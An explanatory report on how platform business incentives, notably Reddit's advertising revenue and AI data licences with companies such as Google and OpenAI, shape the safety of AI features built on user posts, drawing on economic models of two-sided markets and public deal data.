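# How platform business incentives shape the safety of AI features built on user content

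## What platforms do with what their users post

Online platforms such as Reddit, X, Stack Overflow and Meta's Facebook and Instagram depend on user content, which is the text, images, video and votes that people post without working for the company. For years the platforms earned money from this material mainly by showing it alongside advertisements. They now also sell access to it to companies that develop artificial intelligence, and build their own AI features on it. An AI feature is a product function, such as an answer box, a summary or an image editor, that uses a generative model to produce its output. The safety of such a feature depends on its engineering and on the platform's business, including who pays the platform, who can leave it and who can penalize it for mistakes.

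Reddit, a site of topic forums called subreddits, is unusually well documented because it has been publicly traded since March 2024, publishes quarterly accounts, and has executives who talk openly about selling its data. Meta and X's parent company train large models themselves, so Reddit's numbers do not apply directly to them, but the parties involved are much the same.

### The parties

A contributor posts user content, and a reader only consumes it. Reddit's contributors have written more than 27 billion posts and comments, according to *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026). Most people who visit on a given day add nothing to that total. About 60% of daily visitors (77.7 million of 130.3 million) were logged out in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Reddit plans to make logins the norm* (Rijo, 2026), and logged-out visitors cannot vote or comment.

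Reddit's *Form 10-Q* (2025), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, describes a layered system in which the company sets site-wide rules against harassment, bullying and violence, and each community adds its own. The filing also lists a shortage of volunteer moderators among the risks to the business. These unpaid moderators do much of the checking that makes a forum worth consulting, and so worth building an AI feature on.

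Advertisers supplied $847 million of Reddit's $895 million revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or 94.6%, according to *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m* (Rijo, 2026). These advertisers have no long-term commitments to Reddit, and its ten largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in 2024. The remaining $48 million includes fees from licensees, the AI companies that buy a data licence. A data licence is a contract that lets the buyer train on, retrieve or display a platform's user content.

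One company can have several of these roles. Google licenses content from Reddit and sends readers to Reddit through its search engine. It also supplies the model behind Reddit's answer tool, and competes with that tool by answering questions on its search results page.

User content also includes people outside all of these groups, such as a former employer, a neighbour or someone in the background of a photograph. These people have not agreed to anything and may not know that the post exists.

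### The life of one post

Suppose a woman posts in a home-repair forum about a leaking boiler. She explains which valve she closed, accuses a local plumber by name of botching the installation, and attaches a photograph of herself in her kitchen. Another user replies and praises a brand of sealant without disclosing that he works for the manufacturer.

At first the platform shows the thread to readers next to advertisements, as forums always have. Readers see the whole thread, including its date, its votes and any reply pointing out that she closed the wrong valve. If a moderator suspects the man who commented about sealant, they can remove his comment.

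The platform can also sell access to the thread. Reddit's user agreement, as quoted by Saltman in *Reddit Sells Your Posts to Train AI. How to Make It Stop*, gives the company a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to what its users write. The licence expressly covers AI training, and Reddit may pass it on to others. Selling a post to one buyer leaves just as much of it for the next, which makes it what economists call a nonrival good. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, give this as a basic difference between data and commodities like oil, though they note that data loses its usefulness when it ages or is deliberately corrupted. So Reddit can license the boiler thread to both Google and OpenAI and still show it to readers.

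The woman will probably receive nothing from those sales. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) collected 73 publicly disclosed data deals and found six that mention sharing revenue with the people who made the material. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that 17 of 24 major deals paid only intermediaries. Both counts are rough because most deals are at least partly private, but both suggest that most deals don't pay the people who made the material.

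The buyer may use the post for training or for retrieval, and the difference matters a good deal for safety.

A generative model is a program that produces new text or images. A text model uses the words so far to compute a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers that are set by training on a body of data. For each passage in the data, the developer's software measures how far the model's predictions fell short of the words that actually followed, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, η is a small step size, L is the error on the passage and ∇L(θ) is the slope of that error with respect to each parameter. With invented numbers,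 a model that gave "valve" a 20% chance after "first close the isolation" might give it 20.01% after one step on the boiler post.

After training, the post no longer exists inside the model as a separate item. It survives as a great many tiny shifts, mixed up with the shifts from everything else. (Sometimes a model does reproduce training text or images almost exactly, as Jia and colleagues note, but nobody can find the passage in the parameters and cut it out.)

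Retrieval looks up stored posts when somebody asks a question and gives them to the model as material for its answer, without changing the model's parameters. A common method turns each stored post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the question, and picks the closest matches. If the boiler post scores 0.92 for similarity to a new question, the sealant reply 0.88 and a thread about radiators 0.31, the software might paste the top two into the model's input and ask for a summary.

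A platform can use its users' posts in its own AI feature. When Reddit Answers launched, Android Authority reported that it takes a question in ordinary language and returns a summary of relevant posts with links to them. Reddit (2025) later told investors that more than 75 million people a week were searching on Reddit and that it had begun building Answers into the main search.

Outside search engines and chatbots also retrieve the post, and their users may never visit the forum. CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025) cites figures from the analytics firm Profound in which Reddit was the most cited site in Google's AI Overviews and in Perplexity's answers between August 2024 and June 2025, and the second most cited in ChatGPT's. Such rankings can change quickly. Saltman reports that, by the marketing firm Semrush's count, Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations dropped from around 60%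 to around 10% within six weeks in late 2025.

Some of this outside retrieval is unlicensed. According to SDNY Blog, Reddit has sued Perplexity and several data-scraping firms, alleging that they copied its posts, partly from Google's search results, to feed an "answer engine". Whether or not the retrieval is licensed, visitors who get an answer on another site tend to stay there. Reddit says that visits from search engines are falling, and *Reddit CEO Says Google's AI Mode 'Does Not Drive Traffic'* (Southern, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Steve Huffman, cites Google's AI products as a cause. In October 2026 Huffman announced that Reddit would become mainly a site for people who log in. One of his reasons was that most unauthorised copying happens through public pages, though he gave no figure.

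### What deletion reaches

Suppose the woman regrets naming the plumber and deletes her post. Retrieval needs a stored copy, so once the platform removes the post from its index, the AI feature can no longer retrieve it to answer questions.

Reddit relies on its contracts to cover the copies that licensees hold. Its policy bars licensees from using deleted posts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024). PPC Land reports that a software channel called the Compliance API automatically passes deletions on to them. Outsiders can do little to check how quickly or fully licensees comply. Deleting a post does not remove copies held by scrapers or quotations of it in replies.

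Training is harder to undo. To remove the post's influence exactly, a developer would need to know how much it contributed to each parameter's current value. Ordinary training doesn't record this, and every later step built on parameters the post had already changed. Retraining without the post would remove its influence, but at roughly the cost of the original run, and no developer will do that for one deleted comment. Cheaper approximate methods, called machine unlearning, exist, and a filter can block particular outputs without changing the parameters. Saltman, whose company sells software for deleting posts, concedes that deletion does nothing to a finished model, an admission that carries some weight because it goes against the company's commercial interest. Deletion can still keep the post out of the next training run, so its influence may fade as newer models replace the old one.

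Reddit has used this difficulty in its lawsuit against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The Decoder reports that Reddit argued nobody can confirm, without a licence, whether deleted posts are still embedded in Claude. That is a fair point, but a licence solves only part of the problem. A licensee that trained on the boiler post in March and received the deletion notice in June can stop retrieving the post in June, but the model it trained in March stays the same.

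Users may not understand any of this. *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, a study of why people remove what they wrote, notes that researchers do not know whether Reddit users understand that their messages can survive deletion.

### Four harms

An AI feature built on user content is safe if it avoids four kinds of harm, and the boiler thread could lead to all four.

An AI feature can give readers dangerous or false answers. For example, a valve that suits one boiler may be wrong for another, and a summary can leave out the reply that said so. CJR describes the best-known example, in which Google's AI Overviews presented a Reddit joke as information and produced a pizza recipe with glue in it.

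An AI summary of forum posts can make false statements about third parties. When one annoyed customer complains about a plumber, forum readers can see that the complaint comes from one person. A summary may state as fact that the plumber does bad work, or attribute the complaint to another plumber with the same name.

An AI feature built on user content can expose what people have posted or sexualize it. An image editor might turn a photo of a user in their kitchen into a nude. An answer box might show an old post about an illness to someone who has worked out who is behind the username. In both cases, the user posted the material voluntarily, and the harm comes from what the feature does with it afterwards.

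Finally, people can manipulate the answers with planted posts. CJR describes brands flooding threads with AI-generated posts to become more visible. Retrieval makes this easier because a few posts can be enough. If a feature builds each answer from five posts, a company that planted three of them has a majority, however many honest posts are in the archive.

Copyright disputes are about whether someone had permission to copy, which does not determine whether an AI answer is accurate or harmless. A fully licensed post can still lead an AI feature to recommend putting glue on pizza. The parties often conflate copyright with safety. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, told Fortune (2025) that licensing agreements let the company enforce users' right to delete, protect their privacy and keep spammers away from them. These protections are real, and they also give Reddit a good argument for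 making AI companies pay. In Reddit's case against Anthropic, Anthropic's lawyers maintained that there is "no qualitative difference" between Reddit's claims and copyright claims, and a Reddit spokesperson replied that the case "isn't about copyright at all", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*.

Safety also differs from general product quality. If answers about boilers are slow or dull, people stop using the feature, and the platform soon sees this in its usage figures. Those figures are bad at catching a fluent answer that names the wrong valve, because the reader may be satisfied with it until following it causes a flood.

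### Which losses reach the accounts

A harm affects a company's accounts only if it leads someone to spend less with the company or make it pay. Losing advertisers reduces revenue directly. If advertisers who supply 1% of Reddit's advertising revenue left, Reddit would lose about $8.5 million a quarter. If every licensee left, it would lose at most its $48 million of other revenue.

Readers bring in revenue through the ads they see, and some bring in more than others. Huffman told Fischer that the app and logged-in users bring in over 80% of what Reddit earns from its audience. Assuming that group is the 40% of daily visitors who log in, each of them brings in about six times as much as a logged-out visitor. This estimate is crude because some people use the app without an account, but it is consistent with the company's statement that logged-in users are about five times as engaged.

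Contributors and moderators affect revenue mostly by staying or leaving. In its 2025 filing, Reddit warns that objectionable content could drive away users and that advertisers could then leave too. Someone who takes bad advice from an outside chatbot is likely to blame the chatbot's owner, even if the advice began as a Reddit comment. That person buys no advertising and may not have a Reddit account to close, so there is no obvious way for the loss to affect Reddit's finances unless it leads to a lawsuit or a newspaper story.

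Whether these parties' losses change what the platform builds depends on which of them also cost the platform money, how soon, and how much.

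## How two-sided markets decide whose interests count

A company that earns its money from one group by attracting another must decide what to charge each group and how well to treat it. Economists call this a two-sided market, in which an intermediary serves two groups and each group's gain depends on how many members of the other take part. *Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Armstrong, 2005) uses essentially this definition. For example, advertisers gain more from Reddit when more people read it. A cross-side effect is the benefit or harm that one more member of one group brings to the other. It can be negative, since one more advertiser usually makes the site slightly worse for readers.

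Rochet and Tirole (2005), in *Two-Sided Markets*, set a stricter test. A market is two-sided if the amount of business depends on how the platform divides its charge for an interaction between the two sides, even when the total charge stays the same. A sales tax fails this test because if the government collects it from the customer instead of the shop, the shop lowers its price to match and sales don't change. Advertising passes. Suppose a platform charges an advertiser 1 cent each time a reader sees an ad. If it moves half of that charge to the reader, many readers will leave, and the advertiser has no practical way to reimburse them.

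An ordinary reseller buys goods and sells them on at a markup, so its supplier is paid no matter how many customers the reseller later attracts. The line between resellers and two-sided platforms is not sharp. Rochet and Tirole note that any firm brings workers and customers together and so is two-sided by their own definition. But they add that competition often fixes both the wage and the price, which leaves the firm no room to shift charges between the two sides. Weyl (2009), in *A Price Theory of Multi-Sided Platforms*, likewise recommends treating a firm without power over its prices as a distributor.

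Reddit's licensing is closer to resale than its advertising is. Licensees gain from having more contributors, but contributors gain nothing when Reddit signs another licensee. Reddit already has the posts, so it doesn't need to persuade contributors before each sale.

### Why readers pay nothing

Armstrong's model, as Weyl restates it, gives the price that a profit-maximizing monopoly charges one group, here readers:

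P = C − bN + μ

C is the cost of serving one more reader. That reader brings advertisers a total benefit of bN, where b is the gain to each advertiser and N is the number of advertisers. The last term, μ, measures market power. It equals the number of readers divided by the number who would leave if the price rose by $1, so it is large when readers have few alternatives.

Suppose a reader costs $2 a year to serve, and 100 advertisers each gain 5 cents a year from having one more reader, for a total of $5. If raising the price by 1 cent would drive away 1% of readers, μ is $1. The price is then 2 − 5 + 1, or −$2, so the platform would like to pay people to read. But cash would attract bots and people who sign up and never look at an ad, so platforms usually charge nothing and provide the rest of the subsidy as free storage or a better app.

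Reddit's accounts fit this pattern. Its advertising revenue in the third quarter of 2026 comes to $6.50 per daily visitor. Rijo reports a gross margin of 91.5%, which implies direct costs of about $76 million, or 58 cents per daily visitor. These figures are averages, whereas the formula uses the cost and benefit of one additional visitor, but the gap between revenue and cost is so wide that a fee for reading would make little sense.

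Readers pay nothing because they are valuable to somebody else, and a platform that earns $6.50 a quarter from a visitor has a good reason to keep her. The popular saying "if you aren't paying, you are the product" therefore wrongly implies that people who pay nothing don't count. If platforms neglect the people who use them for free, the reason must be something other than the zero price.

### The user about to leave

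One possible account of whose interests count comes from the economist Michael Spence, who argued in 1975 that a monopolist choosing the quality of its product attends to the marginal customer, the one about to leave, rather than the average one. Weyl applies this to platforms. A platform that charges everyone the same price can raise it only until the marginal user leaves, so the platform earns from an improvement only what that user would pay for it.

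A safety check on AI answers might cost $1 per reader and be worth $3 to the average reader but only 50 cents to the marginal one, who is close to leaving. With a million readers, the check costs $1 million and is worth $3 million to them. But the platform can raise its price by only 50 cents before readers start to leave, so it collects $500,000 and loses $500,000 on the check. A free platform would show more ads instead of raising its price. If ads that annoy a reader as much as a 50-cent price rise bring in $1.20 per reader, the platform makes money on the check.

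The distortion depends on how users differ. It doesn't arise in Armstrong's model, because every member of a group places the same value on the other side. Weyl gives two opposite examples. Loyal American Express cardholders care more than marginal ones about how many shops take the card, so the company puts too little effort into recruiting shops. Loyal readers of the *New York Times* dislike advertising more than marginal readers do, so the paper may carry too much of it. Weyl offers both as illustrations, without data, and cites research disputing that readers dislike advertising.

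A platform that designs for the readers about to leave can also build too much safety. After a widely reported failure, those readers may be the nervous ones. If they value a safety check at $4 while the average reader values it at 50 cents, the platform will build it even though it costs more than it is worth to readers as a whole.

Weyl's basic model treats all members of a group as equally valuable to the other side, but on Reddit a logged-out visitor brings in only about a sixth as much as a logged-in one. Rijo reports that the company warned daily visitors could fall by a "low-double-digit percentage" in the fourth quarter if the decline in search traffic continues. If 12% of visitors left, all of them logged out, Reddit would lose only $34 million a quarter, or 4% of its advertising revenue. This weakens the commercial case for a safety check that mainly protects passing readers.

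### Licensees and the platform's own AI feature

Licensees are another group that pays the platform. Weyl shows that the pricing rule extends to any number of groups, each with its own benefit to subtract. If one more contributor is worth $5 to advertisers and $1 to licensees, the ideal price in the earlier example drops from minus $2 to minus $3. Licence revenue therefore gives the platform more reason to attract contributors, especially those who write what licensees want. The effect is still small at Reddit, where all revenue outside advertising, including licence fees, comes to 37 cents per daily visitor, though it grew 35% over the year.

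Licensees and the forum can want different things. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) models an AI company that ranks questions by how much its model would learn from the answers and passes the top-ranked ones to a forum. In simulations, the value of the forum's data to the company was systematically misaligned with what engaged the community. This could help or hurt safety, since a licensee has the same reason as a reader to want honest answers and no planted ones, but less reason to care whether a contributor regrets posting a photograph of her kitchen.

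The platform's own AI feature competes with contributors for readers. Someone who gets an answer about their boiler from a summary may never open the thread. The contributor who wrote the post then loses the replies and votes that were their only reward, and the thread loses a reader who might have corrected it.

The best evidence on this rivalry is *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026), which tracked 105,012 Reddit communities from January 2024 to July 2025. Google's policy excludes sexually explicit communities from its AI Overviews but not from ordinary search results, so those communities served as a comparison group. After Google extended the summaries to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the other communities rose by 12.0% relative to the explicit ones. The effect was 2.3 times as large in communities built on opinion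 and experience as in factual ones, presumably because a summary can replace a factual answer more easily than a long discussion.

Then Google launched AI Mode, which takes follow-up questions. Experience-based communities lost their extra gain in comments, and their extra gain in the number of people commenting shrank by 59%. A platform that builds its own conversational answer box should probably expect an effect closer to AI Mode's. However, the study found no clear effect on new posts, and explicit communities may have changed for other reasons. The outlook is worse for factual forums. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which questions on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. Fewer visits are not necessarily a harm, though. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), a study of Wikipedia, notes that readers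 may be finding their answers faster.

The same AI feature competes with the companies that license the platform's content, so the platform sells material to its rivals. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) models a content firm that chooses how much of its data to share with an AI company, which then decides whether to buy the rest from experts. In the paper's worked example, having all the users is worth 1 to either company, a full set of expert data costs 0.32, and the content firm must *pay* 0.1 to hand over a full set of its own data.

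If the firm shares nothing, the AI company buys all its data from experts and takes every user. If the firm shares 68% of its data, the remaining expert data is no longer worth buying, and the firm keeps 32% of the users. After the 0.068 cost of sharing, its payoff is 0.252 instead of zero. The result depends on experts being able to reproduce the firm's data, which is more plausible for boiler manuals than for people's accounts of an illness. Neither company's payoff in this model accounts for accuracy or the people who wrote the data.

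### When the forum shrinks

Other models describe what happens to users over time. In Taitler and Ben-Porat's *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (2024), users choose in each round between an AI service and a forum. The AI's answers become more outdated until its owner retrains it, while the forum improves as more people use it. The title refers to a traffic paradox in which adding a road can slow everyone down.

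In their example, a freshly trained AI gives each user a benefit of 3, which halves every round until the AI is retrained. A forum gives each user 1 if everyone uses it. If the owner trains the AI only once, 64% of users are still with it in the fourth round, although the average benefit has dropped to 0.37. The forum is no better by then because most of its members have left. After the sixth round, users have gained less in total than they would have without the AI. The owner would earn most by training in 7 of 20 rounds, which here leaves users better off than they would be without the AI. With other numbers, the most profitable schedule leaves them worse off.

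The forum in this model is passive and neither sells its data nor builds an AI feature. Retrieval also weakens the result, because a system that looks up last week's posts becomes outdated more slowly than one that relies on training alone.

*When Search Eats the Web* (2026) also predicts that, as AI answers reduce the traffic that pays for content, the best publishers withdraw early because they have better alternatives. If forums work the same way, the heating engineer who corrects bad advice leaves before the person who was guessing, and answers get worse faster than the number of contributors falls. Forums may differ, since the model concerns publishers who depend on traffic for income and most people on forums are unpaid. The contributors who remain may also let AI write for them. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) proves that, once creators have such tools,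 the content mix is distorted under every payment scheme studied unless the AI is perfectly trained.

### The argument that platforms neglect contributors

None of these models includes a contributor's safety as a quantity that the platform chooses. The theory still supports an argument about it:

1. A platform spends on a group's safety only as far as the spending raises its profit.
2. Contributors pay no fee, so their safety affects profit mainly through whether they stay and keep posting.
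3. One policy covers everybody, so the platform responds to the contributor who is about to leave.
4. The contributors with the most at stake are seldom the ones about to leave.
5. Nobody else who pays the platform, or can make it pay, wants the same protection.
6. Therefore the platform spends less on contributors' safety than that safety is worth to them.

Assuming that a platform maximizes profit is a simplification, because executives have other motives, but it is a fair starting point for a listed company. Reddit's contributors pay no fee, but that alone does little to harm their interests, because they are valuable to advertisers. The argument depends mostly on the claim that people with a lot at stake seldom leave. Weyl compares the marginal user to a tourist, because resorts cater to visitors, who can go elsewhere, rather than to residents, who can't. Someone with ten years of posts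 about her illness is like a resident. She has the most to lose if an AI feature exposes her, but her friends and reputation are on the forum, which makes it hard to leave. Someone who finds a sexualized edit of her own photograph may well leave the same day, so the claim fails for her, but she leaves too late to prevent the harm.

Stock-image marketplaces are a hard case for the argument, because their creators can leave and take their work with them. On Shutterstock and Adobe Stock, customers can buy a photograph or generate an image with AI trained on the photographers' work. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) model such a marketplace with two photographers, one better than the other, and assume that a photographer who leaves withdraws her training data.

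We can apply the model's formulas to two photographers whose quality is 0.8 and 0.6. Each keeps half of her sales revenue, and staying on the platform costs the weaker one 0.025. The platform does best by pricing photographs at 0.50 and AI images at 0.70. The weaker photographer then sells to 10% of customers and earns 0.025, just enough to cover her cost of staying. If photographs were priced at 0.55, she would sell to only 5% of customers and earn about 0.014. She would leave, and the AI images would get worse without her pictures. The threat of exit therefore restrains the platform, at least until it has to pay creators out of AI revenue, because she could then afford to stay even if she sold no photographs.

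The protection stops at the weaker photographer's break-even point. Suppose the AI starts putting recognizable people from the photographers' shoots into scenes they never agreed to. The platform has to stop this or lose the weaker photographer's data if she would leave over it. If she would stay, the platform has no commercial reason to act, even if the better photographer objects strongly but earns enough to stay too. This extends the result of Luo and colleagues, who model prices, not safety. It also holds only if withdrawing a picture keeps it out of future training, which depends on the marketplace's contract.

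Contributors lose much of this leverage once the platform has sold its archive of their posts. Suppose a contributor's old posts earn the platform $8 a year in licence fees, while her new ones earn $2 in fees and $5 from advertising. If she could take all her posts with her, her departure would cost the platform $15, so it would be worth spending $10 on a privacy protection to keep her. Once licensees have paid for permanent copies of the old posts, her departure costs only $7, and the same protection is no longer worth providing.

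Reddit earns far more from advertising than from licences, and advertising needs people to keep coming back. Licensees also want fresh posts for retrieval. Active contributors therefore keep most of their bargaining power even after Reddit licenses their posts. People who stopped posting years ago have little bargaining power beyond being able to delete threads that still draw visitors. Someone who never had an account, such as a plumber named in another person's post, can't put pressure on Reddit by leaving. Economists call the effect of one person's data sharing on someone else a data externality.

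The best evidence that some paying customers want contributors protected is that advertisers leave after a scandal. Reddit's advertising revenue over the four quarters to September 2026 totalled about $2.9 billion. If an image tool has a 5% chance each year of causing a scandal, and advertisers supplying a tenth of that revenue would then stay away for a year, the expected loss is about $15 million a year. A check that removed the risk would be worth roughly that much to the company, even if no contributor threatened to leave. Liability rules can increase this amount by making the platform pay victims directly.

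However, advertisers respond to embarrassment, which overlaps only partly with harm. A company that dislikes appearing beside frank talk about addiction may want the platform to hide a forum that the people posting there depend on. If an answer box helps one man find his former wife's old posts about her depression, the story will probably never reach a newspaper, and no advertiser will leave over it.

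## Data licences: what is sold, to whom and for how much

Contributors' control over their posts after a platform licenses them depends on the platform's contract with the AI company. Platforms seldom publish these contracts, so outsiders learn about them from announcements, securities filings and press reports, which contain much more about money than about safety.

### What a licence can grant

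A training licence lets the buyer copy an archive and train a model on it. The buyer still benefits after the contract ends because the model stays trained. A live-access licence gives the buyer a continuing feed through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software request data from another's. The buyer can retrieve posts written that morning but loses the feed when the contract ends. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas treat the two as different goods, calling the first a corpus (a large collection) and the second a stream, for which the seller charges by access.

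Reddit sells real-time feeds of its posts and licences to train AI models on them, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024), a draft of the document that a company files before it first sells shares to the public. Customers who exceed a usage limit can pay for the feeds of "anonymous, public discussion". Some uses of the feeds, such as algorithmic trading, don't involve generative AI. Reddit expects model developers to update their models as new posts arrive.

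Display rights let the buyer show posts, or excerpts from them, in its own product. The seller can ask for links in return, since readers who click them see the platform's ads. Those readers also see the whole thread, including any replies that correct bad advice in the post. A link is probably the cheapest safety measure a licence can contain, but it protects only readers who click it.

Buyers can pay for data partly in services. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that News Corp, the newspaper publisher, receives cash from OpenAI and credits to spend on its models. They warn that such payments tie the seller to the buyer, because switching becomes expensive once a product depends on the buyer's model. Reddit faces some of this risk because its answer tool runs on Google's model.

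Most large contracts set a fixed fee for a whole archive or feed. Google reportedly pays Reddit $60 million a year. Reddit held 17 billion posts and comments at the end of 2023, so the fee comes to about a third of a cent per item a year. Paying someone 10 cents to check each item would cost $1.7 billion, or about 28 times the annual fee. Reddit could limit its checks to the posts that buyers retrieve often, but buyers would have to report which ones those are.

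### Deletion, safety duties and audits

Public documents give the most detail about deletion, which Reddit's policy requires licensees to honour. The filing's summary of the licensing business describes what customers can do with posts but mentions no duty to test the answers they build from them. In their market surveys, Jia and colleagues record whether each deal involves recurring payments or a revenue share, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas record each deal's structure, compensation and exclusivity. Neither survey has a category for safety duties or audit rights, so their data can't show how common those terms are.

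There is a commercial reason to expect few safety-testing duties in data licences. If testing answers about boilers, medicines and similar topics would cost Google $5 million a year, Google would offer Reddit $55 million for a licence that required it, instead of $60 million. Reddit would accept only if the testing was worth at least $5 million to it. But Reddit gains little from preventing a flood caused by a wrong answer about boilers, because the victim will blame Google. Reddit has more reason to require Google to delete removed posts, because this protects Reddit's own contributors, who might otherwise post less.

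A deletion rule is also fairly easy to audit where the buyer uses retrieval. The platform could plant posts containing unique phrases, delete them, and ask the buyer's product about them a month later. If the buyer had missed 5% of deletions, 100 planted posts would have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of revealing at least one miss, provided the product could find every post it still held. Reddit used a similar method to look for scraping. Its complaint against Perplexity described a test post that only Google's search engine could reach and alleged that the content appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. The test works much less well where the buyer trains a model on the posts, because a model rarely repeats any one post.

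### Reddit's contracts

The first figure that Reddit published for its licensing business was $203 million. This was the "aggregate contract value" of arrangements signed in January 2024 with terms of two to three years, according to the filing as quoted by Secfi, a firm that advises holders of start-up shares. Reddit expected at least $66.4 million of that in 2024, according to Fortune (2024). 404 Media also described the $203 million as money that the contracts would bring in over the next two to three years. Jia and colleagues instead write that Reddit had "banked" this sum by early 2024, citing a news headline to the same effect.

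Reddit can't have collected $203 million from data licences by February 2024. Its revenue in 2023 was $804 million, about 98% of it from advertising, which leaves only about $16 million from everything else. In its draft filing that February, Reddit also said that licensing and its other new ventures had not yet produced meaningful revenue.

404 Media cites a Reuters report that Google pays Reddit $60 million a year. If that contract was among those signed in January and Google paid for the full year, other licensees accounted for as little as $6.4 million of the minimum that Reddit expected for 2024. Public accounts don't make clear whether the Google contract was signed that month.

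OpenAI followed with its own Reddit licence in May 2024, for an undisclosed sum. Taitler and colleagues note that the agreement gave OpenAI access to Reddit's Data API. OpenAI also agreed to advertise on Reddit and to supply models for new features there. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, held 8.7% of Reddit before the share sale, a stake that Robison (2024) valued at around $435 million. OpenAI said that its chief operating officer led the negotiations and its independent directors approved the deal. Altman's stake gave him a personal interest in Reddit's side of the deal, which makes the undisclosed price harder to interpret.

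All these contracts together now bring in no more than Reddit's non-advertising revenue, which was $48 million in the third quarter of 2026, or 5.4% of total revenue. That was up from $43 million in the previous quarter and $36 million a year earlier (Reddit, 2025).

Some of the $48 million comes from Premium memberships, which remove ads (MarketBeat, 2025), and from Reddit's share of digital avatar sales. If such products brought in all of the $16 million that Reddit earned outside advertising in 2023, and their sales have not changed, they bring in about $4 million a quarter. Licensing would then account for roughly $44 million, of which Google's reported fee would be $15 million. This estimate is rough because Reddit may have sold some data before 2024 and sales of the other products may have changed.

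### The renewal

In January 2024 Reddit signed contracts of two to three years, which expire between January 2026 and January 2027. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Reddit was in early talks with Google about a new deal and had floated a price that would rise as its posts became more important to AI answers. The deal was still unsettled in July 2026, when Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google*, a Spanish news report, said Reddit was debating whether to renew at all because Google's AI search was taking its traffic. EMARKETER's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook* reported that investors were worried about the dispute.

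The old fee also matters less to Reddit than it did. Google's $60 million equalled 7.5% of Reddit's 2023 revenue but only 1.9% of the roughly $3.09 billion Reddit took in over the four quarters to September 2026. Reddit can now afford to lose the contract, which improves its position in the talks.

If its contract with Reddit lapses, Google will keep whatever its models have already learned. Reddit's archive grew from about 17 billion posts and comments at the end of 2023 to more than 27 billion in 2026, and a licensee with live access could use the new ones throughout. A licensee whose contract lapses loses access to future posts and comments, perhaps 3.5 billion a year. This strengthens Reddit's bargaining position in subjects where answers go out of date quickly, such as phones or travel, but does little for it in subjects like plumbing, where answers change slowly.

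Usage-based pricing would change Reddit's incentives to moderate content. To charge for each use, Reddit would need to know how often each post contributes to an answer, and it could use the same records to decide which threads to check first. But Reddit would also earn more from frequently used posts, whether or not they were accurate. At 1 cent per use, a planted recommendation for a brand of sealant that contributed to a million answers would earn Reddit $10,000, and removing it would end that income. A sensible buyer would refuse to pay for planted posts, so Reddit's income from them would depend largely on who decides which posts count as planted. With a flat fee, removing the thread has no direct effect on Reddit's income.

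### Falling referrals and the login test

Google matters to Reddit mostly because it sends visitors. In a 2024 draft filing, Reddit warned that a search engine might change its rankings "for competitive or other purposes" and so reduce Reddit's traffic. Referrals later fell, though Reddit blames AI answers. Rijo reports that they dropped "meaningfully" in the third quarter of 2026, and by more than a million a week in October.

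Losing 12% of daily visitors, all of them logged out, would cost Reddit about $136 million a year in advertising, more than twice what Google reportedly pays for its licence. The licence may still be worthwhile, because Reddit could lose some of those visitors without it. Google can already read Reddit's public pages in order to rank them, and its AI products could draw on other forums. Only the visitors Reddit loses because of the licence should be weighed against the fee, and nobody outside the companies can measure how many there are.

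If Reddit refuses to renew a licence, its public pages stay open to search engines and scrapers. Putting them behind a login closes them to both, so a company that wants Reddit's posts would have more reason to pay for them. Huffman announced a login-only test in October 2026, as part of the wider move towards accounts.

Licence fees alone could hardly justify making Reddit's visitors log in. Logged-out visitors on the web bring in up to a fifth of its advertising revenue, or about $170 million a quarter, which is three and a half times all of its non-advertising revenue. The plan makes more sense as a way to get people to sign up. If a logged-in visitor is worth six times as much as a logged-out one, Reddit breaks even when one in six logged-out visitors, about 13 million people, creates an account and the rest leave for good. This assumes that new members become as active as existing ones,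 and people who sign up only to read one thread probably won't.

A login wall on Reddit would protect contributors from some scraping, but it could also make licensed AI answers riskier for readers. Someone who gets incorrect boiler advice from a chatbot and clicks the link would reach a login page instead of the thread that corrects it, and many people would go back to the summary. Reddit could avoid this by letting visitors from such links read one thread without an account, though scrapers would then try to get in the same way.

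### What 73 public deals reveal

Jia and colleagues compiled their list of 73 deals from press reports, company announcements and public filings. They recorded each deal's buyer, seller, year, type of material and any disclosed payment. News accounts for 26 of the deals, images for 16, academic work for 15 and user-generated material for 14. OpenAI is the buyer in 24 deals, Google in six and the answer engine Perplexity in three, together making up 45% of the list.

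The amount paid is not public for 57 of the deals. Six deals include a share for the people who made the material, but the amount of that share is published for only one of them, in which HarperCollins authors receive $2,500 per book. This fits the account of Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, in which the buyer pays $5,000 per title and the publisher splits it equally with the author.

The study puts the total disclosed value at $677.3 million, which is the exact sum of its entries, but it doesn't count them consistently. News Corp's $250 million, 37% of the total, covers five years, while Reddit's deal with Google is counted for a single year, at $60 million. Four image contracts reportedly worth $25–50 million each are counted at $25 million each. Counting those contracts at $50 million each and Reddit's deal for three years would add $220 million to the total.

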